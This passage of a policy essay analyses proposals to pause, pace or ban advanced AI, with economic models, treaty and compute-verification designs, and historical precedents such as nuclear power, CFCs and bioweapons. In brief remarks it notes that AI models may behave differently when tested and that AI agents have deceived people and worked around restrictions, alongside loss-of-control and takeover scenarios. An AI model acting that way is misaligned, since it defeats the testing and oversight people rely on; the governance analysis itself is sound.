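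Private firms would switch to a new technology too early, because they do not pay for all the damage it causes. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector based on the expected damage that its firms ignore. Under their figures, a firm that ignores damage equal to its whole output would face a tax starting at 36% of output if growth is 2.6%. If growth is 3.8%, the tax would start at 250% of output, which amounts to a ban.

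A single tax rate for every sector cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so the most dangerous ones might still adopt it first. Regulators could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others choose freely. The paper calls this a regulatory sandbox.

These waiting times should not be applied directly to superintelligence. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it does not work with Jones's 10% growth rate. It also confines the damage to sectors that have adopted the technology, while a superintelligence could harm people who had never used it. Its most questionable assumption is that society learns equally fast regardless of how many sectors use the technology.

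### Learning by using

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that regulators can discover harms only when people use AI in the real world. In that case they learn nothing by waiting, and should generally favour faster adoption so that they can find harms and respond sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can later stop using the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument published by Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

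Acemoglu and Lensman also use education as an example, but as a reason to wait. Once schools depend on language models, removing the models may be impossible, even if they prove to harm learning. Both points can be true, and a small example shows how they combine. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good, so that full use is worth 100 a year, and a 20% chance of being bad, so that full use does 300 a year of harm. A trial at one-tenth of full scale has a tenth of the effect. The table shows the ten-year expected value of each first-year choice, if society makes the best choices afterwards. In the first two columns, any use reveals after a year whether the technology is good or bad. In the third, society learns this after a year even if nobody uses the technology.

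| First year | Use reveals the truth, use is permanent | Use reveals the truth, use can stop | Time reveals the truth, use is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 200 | **740** | 200 |
| One-tenth use | **668** | 722 | 668 |
| No use | 594 | 660 | **720** |

If people can stop using a technology, they should adopt it at once, as Gans suggests. If they cannot stop but can learn of the harm just by waiting, they should wait. If they cannot stop and can learn of the harm only by using the technology, they should start with a trial. For language models in schools, a trial in a few districts is probably the best choice, because a few districts could give up the models more easily than a whole country could.

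### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that may be good or bad, and that people learn about both by waiting and by using it. A company decides how far to scale up the technology and cannot scale it back down. The company tends to go too fast because it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or loses less if it is bad. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who does not know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

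Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst-case outcome for society than an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given only what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster. The company may go slower without penalty. The regulator updates the limit as new evidence arrives.

In the worst case, the company knows no more than the regulator and always goes as fast as the limit allows, so society gets exactly what the regulator's own plan would have given it. If the company goes slower, it does so because it sees some value in holding back. The company is more eager than society, so any reason it has to hold back is an even stronger reason for society to want caution. Society therefore never loses when the company stays below the limit.

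Taxes can sometimes give an equally good guarantee. But if the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only policy that both gives this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. A company therefore cannot gain by scaling up and hoping the regulator will give in.

The theorem also holds if a bad technology can become good over time, for example through safety research, and does so more slowly at larger scales. A slower pace then gives researchers time to reduce the danger as well as measure it.

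The proof assumes that whatever harms society also harms the company, at least a little. A company that profited from a harmful technology would have no reason to go below the limit, however much it knew. The proof also assumes that the regulator can measure how far the company has scaled up, and that both start with the same beliefs about how likely the technology is to be bad. The model has only one company, so it leaves out races between rivals. It also gives no figure for the right speed, which depends on the same uncertain probabilities and losses as in the other models.

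### What turns "proceed" into "wait"

| Model | What people know at the start | What they cannot undo | Who decides | What waiting brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on running AI | The risk and the growth rate | Extinction | One planner for everybody | Nothing |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | How risk depends on technology and speed | Extinction | One planner, who also pays for safety | Longer exposure to existing dangers |
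| Acemoglu and Lensman | The odds and size of a disaster | Adoption, in half of the sectors | A planner, or firms under regulation | Evidence |
| Gans | Little about harms before real use | Possibly nothing | Regulators | Little or no evidence |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The odds, though the company may know more | Any increase in scale | A company, below a regulator's limit | Evidence, and time to reduce the danger |

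In Jones's model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% is enough to change the recommendation from "proceed" to "stop". A more sharply curved utility function has the same effect if AI adds income but not years of life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed becomes a case for slowing down if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed and is large compared with state risk. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting weakens if harms are small, easy to reverse or visible only in use.

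Much of the disagreement disappears when the models are applied to different harms. Gans's argument suits harms that people can see and correct, such as many of the effects on jobs. It does not suit a superintelligence that might escape control on its first use, because a small trial would then be no safer than a full launch. If a bad technology did its full damage even at one-tenth scale, the trial in the earlier example would be worth 128, less than the 200 from full use. Waiting a year would be worth 720 if researchers learned without a trial whether the technology was bad, but only 180 if they learned nothing. A pause on superintelligence is therefore valuable only if researchers can use it to study the danger safely or reduce it.

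## Proposals to ban, pause or slow AI, and what each would cost

Between October 2025 and November 2026, campaigners, researchers and company heads proposed many ways to slow or stop AI. The strictest is a worldwide halt that could last decades, and one of the mildest is a two-week wait inside a single company.

### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The statement sets no end date and does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. In the institute's own polling,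 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be built until it is demonstrably safe.

The statement would leave weaker AI legal, but developers may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore stop development much earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so companies could not train even that model again. The coalition would also ban research that makes training more efficient, since better methods would let companies build stronger models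 within the limit. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers had solved the safety problems, which could take decades.

The treaty's drafters accept that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. The LEAP experts' median forecasts imply 1.15 million more deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow rather than rapid. At that rate, a 20-year halt would lead to roughly 23 million more deaths from those diseases, or 0.3% of the world's population. If superintelligence would end all deaths at once, the same halt would lead to about 1.2 billion more deaths, or 15%. A halt that removed a 10% risk of extinction would save far more lives than the first estimate says would be lost, but fewer than the second, unless future generations are also counted.

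The AI Futures Project's Plan A is less strict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume five years later. Society would therefore get expert-level AI, and probably much of the medical benefit, before the pause began.

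### Slowing American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also proposed four rules that the US government could impose without waiting for other countries.

| Rule | What companies could not do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use computing power for anything except serving customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Fixed shares | Spend less than 70% of computing power on customers, or less than 25% on published safety research | Most of the delay comes early, when AI is less dangerous |
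| Older models only | Use AI trained in the past nine months for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Run an existential risk above, for example, 1% a month | Assessors must estimate the risk, under pressure from companies |

The pause would be a stopgap until another rule was ready. The group would start firmly slowing companies no later than when AI fully automates software engineering. If China kept going, the rules could last about a year. Chinese companies are four to eight months behind, but much of their progress comes from copying American work, so the group thinks they would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. The draft treaty's estimate is six months. If China were about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again.

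Customers would keep the existing models, with more computing power to run them, but would wait longer for better ones. On the most generous view of superintelligence, a year's delay would lose the lives of 0.75% of the world's population. A one-year slowdown would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, 75% at full speed and 40% with a risk cap, imply a reduction of 35 points. Even if that guess is ten times too high, the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost.

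In August the group considered the risk cap the best of the four rules, if done well. By November, posts on its blog advised against relying on companies' safety arguments. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would probably give in to pressure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead let companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. They estimate that this would delay the runaway phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent a takeover, but would use it to negotiate something more durable.

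### Amodei's plan and the employees' letter

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that forgoing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the overall pace. Under this law, the government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

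Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Customers would lose little directly because the rule covers only that use. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial".

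*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The last row of the table is Larsen and Dean's estimate.

| Measure | What it would delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
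| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research | The runaway phase of AI progress | 1 year |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate also counts only postponement, so it would understate the delay's value if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

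Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock used the same model of AI progress as Lifland, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. Even if the true delays were twice as long, a 60-day wait would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

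The mildest proposal is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies have now signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed it. The proposal wouldn't ban anything, so it would sacrifice almost none of AI's benefits. Its value is that a government that already has the tools can slow AI quickly if the evidence becomes more worrying.

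### A cap on risk and a deadline

A government that slows its own companies may want to promise that risk will stay below a cap and that a rival will not overtake them. Gan calculated when it could keep both promises. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The government limits the delay to any stage of development to 12 months and the combined risk from three companies to about 4.9% a month.

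The risk in any month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of running the current model, *v* is the speed of progress and *k* is the danger of each step forward. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each addition of 0.69 to it halves the risk.

The most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so *S* must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If a company used all its computing power for safety, *S* would grow by 0.236 × *a* a month, where *a* is the productivity of safety research (Gan's central value is 1). Reaching 4.05 would take 17.2/*a* months. The deadline leaves 18 + 12 = 30 months, so *a* must be at least 0.57 for the company to meet both the cap and the deadline.

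Gan's main plan is to learn first and then develop. The company uses all its computing power for safety for a year. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has four times as much by the end of the year. It can then do the normal 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan meets both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. The total risk is 8% if *a* is 0.69 and 2% if *a* is 1.

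The plan costs just 13% of the value of AI services over five years, even though customers would get no service at all for the first 30 months. The percentage is low only because Gan expects services to be worth much more by the end of the five years. The plan also assumes that companies would keep doubling their computing power during those 30 months without any customers to pay for it, which is hard to believe.

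If *a* is 1, another plan would take less from customers. The company would spend seven and a half months on safety alone and then give customers 39% of its computing power during development. Customers would lose 4.1% of services over five years, though still about half over the first two, and the risk would again be 8%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also considers moving computing power from customers to safety without delaying development, which would reduce the risk only from 75% to 51%.

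All these inputs are judgements, and nobody has measured *a*. Gan derived its central value from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Treating those rules as a one-year pause implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. If the true value of *a* were half as high, a company that slowed just enough to obey the cap would finish about 25 months late, rising to 52 months if it were a quarter as high.

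If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would raise the total risk, because people would spend longer with dangerous models. The AI Futures Project's fixed shares would then raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and a 21-month version of its older-models rule would raise it by 16.8. The cap on monthly risk can also allow a high total. If the risk stayed at 4.9% a month for 30 months, the total would be 77%, higher than at full speed. Gan's plans have a lower total because the monthly risk reaches the cap only at the end.

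### Would companies slow down?

Competing companies have reasons to build AI faster than is good even for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk of doom rises. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though building human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. In the model, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

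Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three companies using illustrative numbers. The companies take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a rule that set the pace to maximize their joint payoff. The slower pace would cut the risk from 75% to about 4%, if safety research is as productive as Gan's central guess. Each company races because it gains customers by arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

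In September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord would not slow the race, though it could reduce risk if the audits led companies to take more care.

### Would countries?

Critics of a moratorium usually argue that any country that stopped would let its rivals take the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, who warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

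Roussel and colleagues reply that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A racing country is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the AI, which is a catastrophe for both. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0. Let *C* be the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. For two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give three ranges:

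- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- If it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

In the wide middle range, a treaty could hold if each country trusted the other to keep it. If the loser still got 30% of the benefit, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. An uneven race is harder to stop. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would join a pause for almost any *C*, but the country behind would join only if *C* were above 3.1.

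The argument is sound within its limits, but leaders act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues say that governments' concern is rising, and cite polls, declarations and new safety institutes. Signing a declaration or opening an institute requires far less of a government than giving up superintelligence would. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban. In the model, pausing is perfectly safe and each country chooses only once, whereas real governments could change their minds every year.

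### Verification as computing power grows

Countries can trust each other more easily when each can check that the others are complying. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so the draft treaty's inspectors would look for the chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Banned research would be harder to detect because it leaves fewer physical traces, so inspectors would rely partly on interviews.

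Domestic rules need similar checks. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company could break almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored computing power. Lifland would therefore begin with regular, audited reports of how companies use all their computing power.

Checking compliance with a pause becomes less useful as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. Both sides keep adding chips, so the time needed falls to 6.9 months after 18.9 months and to 5.7 months after two years. Under Gan's assumptions, once it is below 6.9 months, one of the parties would be better off with no agreement than with enough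 monitoring to deter cheating.

Joint commitments to safety research would extend the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. Both are well short of Plan A's five-year pause, let alone a pause of decades. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a long agreement must limit the number of chips as well as their use. Limiting the number would have a higher economic cost, because the same chips are used to serve customers.

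### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that a pause could shift AI work into military programmes, and that it could leave a stock of unused computing power that makes later progress dangerously fast. Other critics, and some supporters of a pause, point to other dangers.

If only careful companies stop, careless companies or secret government projects may take the lead. Supporters of these proposals answer that an international agreement would bind governments too. They also think the United States has room to slow down alone. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the country has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and the AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. These arguments support one country slowing down for a year or so, but not halting for decades.

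In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. Computing power left unused during a pause could have that effect by speeding up progress afterward, but faster progress also means less time with each dangerous model. In the scenario with the cap and the deadline, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, while a pause that begins after about month 13 raises it. The early pause helps only if doubling the speed of progress no more than doubles the monthly danger from new steps. If the danger rises more than that, critics of a pause could be right. For an international pause, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent named after the nuclear one.

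One objection is that a pause now would come too early and could waste time, if Bostrom is right that a late pause is worth more. Supporters reply that governments need practice and may miss the right moment if they wait for it. Westover compares waiting to braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but all favour a moderate trial.

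**Enforcement gives someone too much power.** The draft treaty proposal concedes that its plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but expects more without it. A government could also use vague risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of computing power are safer in this respect because the same number applies to everyone.

**Companies write the rules for their own benefit.** David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Strict tests and audits could keep smaller competitors out. Westover describes a different kind of capture, in which auditors approve dangerous work and companies continue it with official approval. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying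 the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for either.

Self-interest may still be part of the explanation. In Gan's model of racing companies, the 69-month pace maximizes the companies' joint payoff, not counting the benefit to the public. Companies could therefore want a common speed limit for selfish reasons, and it could still make everyone safer. A simple cap on research computing power, with published audits, would leave companies less room to shape the rules than a system of negotiated safety arguments.

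## How AI resembles the restricted technologies and how it differs

People on both sides of the argument over pausing AI cite older technologies as precedents. The table compares five of them with advanced AI, meaning the superintelligence that some companies hope to build. Its entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Technology | Kind of risk | Worst plausible loss | Reversible? | Substitute | Do small trials reveal the danger? | Who bears the harm; who gains | Actors | Detecting cheating |
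|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly contingent | An epidemic | Research yes, an escape no | Fair: weakened bacteria, artificial genes | Mostly | The public; scientists and patients | Dozens of laboratories | Hard |
| Nuclear power | Mostly contingent | Millions evacuated, or a war with weapons it helped to spread | Closures yes, contamination slowly | Poor where coal fills the gap | Partly | Neighbours; electricity users and people spared coal smoke | Over 30 countries | Easy for reactors, harder for weapons |
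| GM crops | Depends on the trait | Failure of a major crop | Planting yes, escaped genes no | Fair: capsules, fortified food | Mostly | Farmers and wildlife; eaters and seed companies | Many companies, millions of farmers | Moderate |
| CFCs | Inherent | Most of the ozone layer | Over decades | Good | No, the harm is global and delayed | Everyone; makers and users | Under two dozen makers | Fairly easy, from air samples |
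| Altered viruses and mirror bacteria | Inherent | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | Not after an escape | Good for most uses | No, a trial could start the disaster | Everyone; researchers and perhaps patients | A few laboratories | Hard |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | Human extinction | Not after a loss of control | Partial: existing and narrow AI | Partly, but models may behave well only in tests | Everyone; companies, users and patients | A handful of leading companies | Possible for large training runs, hard for research |

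Like today's worried AI researchers, the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 understood a new technique better than anyone else and were the first to warn about it. But gene splicing had no customers then, so little was lost by pausing for seven months, while AI has more than a billion users. The dangers of gene splicing were also easier to test. Researchers could feed mice bacteria that carried a mouse virus without endangering anyone, and AI models, unlike bacteria, may behave differently when they are being tested.

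Nuclear power and advanced AI both depend on materials that governments can trace. Peter Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a small number of factories make nearly all the best AI chips. But a reactor is easier to recognize than a dangerous AI project. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group, points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

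Many writers compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison and finds that it can be useful even where the technologies differ, because failed policies serve as warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in the leading countries' advantage could fail for the same reason. The review covers only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it can't show how often the comparison misleads.

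GM seeds and AI models both spread by copying. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. But nobody has explained how a crop gene would cause a global catastrophe, while AI agents have already deceived people and worked around restrictions. Restrictions on GM crops and on AI can also harm people who had no say in them. The Philippine court's decision harmed malnourished children most, and a halt agreed between the United States and China would affect patients in countries that took no part in the talks.

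Each CFC factory added a little to the damage, so the foam makers who cheated after 2012 did limited harm while everyone else complied. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban that 99% of developers obeyed could still fail completely. CFC makers also had replacements to sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, would leave AI companies some products to sell, since it permits and encourages AI for particular applications that does not advance general abilities. Those products would replace only part of what customers want from general models.

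Mirror bacteria pose the danger most like that of advanced AI, because a single escape might cause a catastrophe and nobody could undo it. Forgoing them would sacrifice much less, however, since chemists can get most of the benefit without them. The similarity is a good reason to take the danger of AI seriously, but a ban on AI would still mean giving up large benefits.

AI becomes much harder to control once someone has trained a dangerous model. Peter Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Until a dangerous model exists, inspectors could look for a few huge data centres, but afterwards they would have to watch small clusters everywhere. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including developing such a model and releasing it. Governments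 could wait until the ozone hole appeared and still phase out CFCs in time, but the equivalent warning for AI might come too late.

### Technologies that people held back from using

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them, starting with geoengineering in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

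The form of geoengineering that Heninger studied would put particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. Heninger estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Yet no country has tried it. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke an informal taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opponents then blocked outdoor experiments. Two teams planned such experiments after 2010, but neither team carried them out. In 2021 a Harvard team put a test flight in Sweden on hold weeks after environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, objected.

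Part of the resistance to geoengineering was circular, because critics said nobody had shown it was safe while opposing the experiments that might have done so. The restraint may also be ending. CleanTechnica (2026), in an article hostile to geoengineering, complains that private companies such as Stardust are developing it for profit without effective regulation.

Heninger found that countries with access to the same nuclear technology made opposite choices. France embraced nuclear power, while Italian voters rejected it in 1987 and again in 2011, when 94% voted against it. Heninger estimates that strict regulation prevents the United States from saving $16 billion a year on electricity and thousands or tens of thousands of lives. The money figure assumes that nuclear power would replace coal for a fifth of American electricity, at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour. If it replaced gas instead,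 the direct saving would be close to zero. Differences between countries' choices matter more for AI, because no country could avoid a superintelligence that escaped from another, whereas Italy could go without reactors whatever France did.

In a human challenge trial, which takes about two months, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. Heninger estimates that these trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. If American deaths are spread evenly over the pandemic, having vaccines two months earlier would have saved about 100,000 lives in the United States. Comparing the years before and after vaccination gives an estimate of only about 20,000.

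Even the lower figure may be too high. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, but also reports that preparing such a trial takes at least eight months. If preparations had begun in January 2020, the trial would have ended in about November, when the ordinary trials reported their results. Researchers could have prepared faster, but that would have meant taking greater risks with the volunteers.

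Korzekwa concludes from the three cases that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence early on. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its development, as happened when American utilities stopped learning to build reactors cheaply. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue these technologies. Cleaner air and a cooler planet benefit everybody, so no company could have collected most of the trillions at stake. AI is more tempting because companies can charge customers for it. Many researchers have already built careers on AI, so a taboo like the one on geoengineering would probably come too late.

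*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, gives a much longer list. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust", and nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works because they forget the weapons that were abandoned or never built.

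However, fear of harm stopped only some of the projects on the list. High costs and political infighting stopped others, and Maas admits that the reasons can be hard to separate. Maas also says that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier. Some abandoned technologies needed years of work before anyone could profit, and a single institution often controlled them. AI companies, by contrast, already sell each system they build on the way to more powerful ones.

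### Is a general-purpose technology the right comparison?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that nobody can hold back AI for long because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the printing press. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, when it adopted one.

These technologies are a poor guide to whether governments can slow AI. Individual inventors developed many of them, while a few very large companies build the leading AI models, using chips that inspectors could count. Fear of extinction also motivates some opposition to AI, but few people opposed electricity for that reason. A pause need not last forever to be useful. If researchers needed 20 years to make superintelligence safe, a delay as long as the Ottoman one would be more than enough.

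AI more closely resembles technologies that frightened people and had powerful companies or armies behind them, such as nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs, GM crops and geoengineering. Campaigners have helped to restrain each of these somewhere. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968, after public opinion had turned against it. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 Soviet nuclear tests planned for 1989. It is hard to tell how much the campaigners mattered, since governments often had financial and diplomatic reasons for restraint too.

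AI's general usefulness makes it harder to restrict. Sweden could abandon its nuclear weapons program without disrupting businesses, whereas a ban on general AI models would affect hospitals, software companies and schools. Comparing AI to electricity is therefore reasonable for estimating the disruption from a broad ban, but not for judging whether a narrower halt on superintelligence is possible.

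### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that they comply. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit what had happened until 1992.

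The convention still achieved something. Heninger notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no country openly has a biological weapons programme and that the taboo against such weapons is strong. A government that has to hide its weapons can't sell them openly or use them to deter an enemy, so it has less reason to make them.

The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't fully explain why countries gave up these weapons, since the United States had already renounced its own in 1969. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, so countries gave up little of military value. Advanced AI would be worth far more to armies and to the rest of the economy, and leading in AI brings a country prestige rather than shame. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale to build weapons of doubtful use, so other governments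 would surely be tempted to cheat on an agreement restricting AI.

An AI treaty could be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention in one respect. A Soviet weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine factory, but a secret project to train a leading model would need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide. Peter Barnett warns, though, that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A treaty that exempted those sites would have much the same weakness as the convention.

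### False alarms and the bias of survival

The older cases give some support to people who want to proceed with AI. In three of the four settled cases, the fears were exaggerated. These were ordinary gene splicing, GM crops and nuclear power, where reactor accidents killed far fewer people than coal smoke did. CFCs are the exception, because the damage to the ozone layer over Antarctica was worse than any model had predicted. The dispute over altered viruses is unresolved.

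A history of false alarms weakens the case for pausing AI but does not defeat it. Suppose someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% cut that estimate by three quarters, to 2.5%, because of this record. A one-year delay that removed a third of the remaining risk would lower it by about 0.8 percentage points. That is still slightly more than the 0.75% of humanity who would die during the year, even if superintelligence would have saved them all.

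In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that engineers make complicated systems safe by trying them and correcting the faults they find, and that a pause would interrupt this process. Belrose argues that safety research before 2020 achieved little because researchers had no powerful models to study. This is a good argument against pausing too early, but it is weaker now because researchers could spend years studying the models of 2026, which are far more capable than those Belrose had in mind. Belrose also thought that safety research was going well, which is harder to believe after the incidents of 2026.

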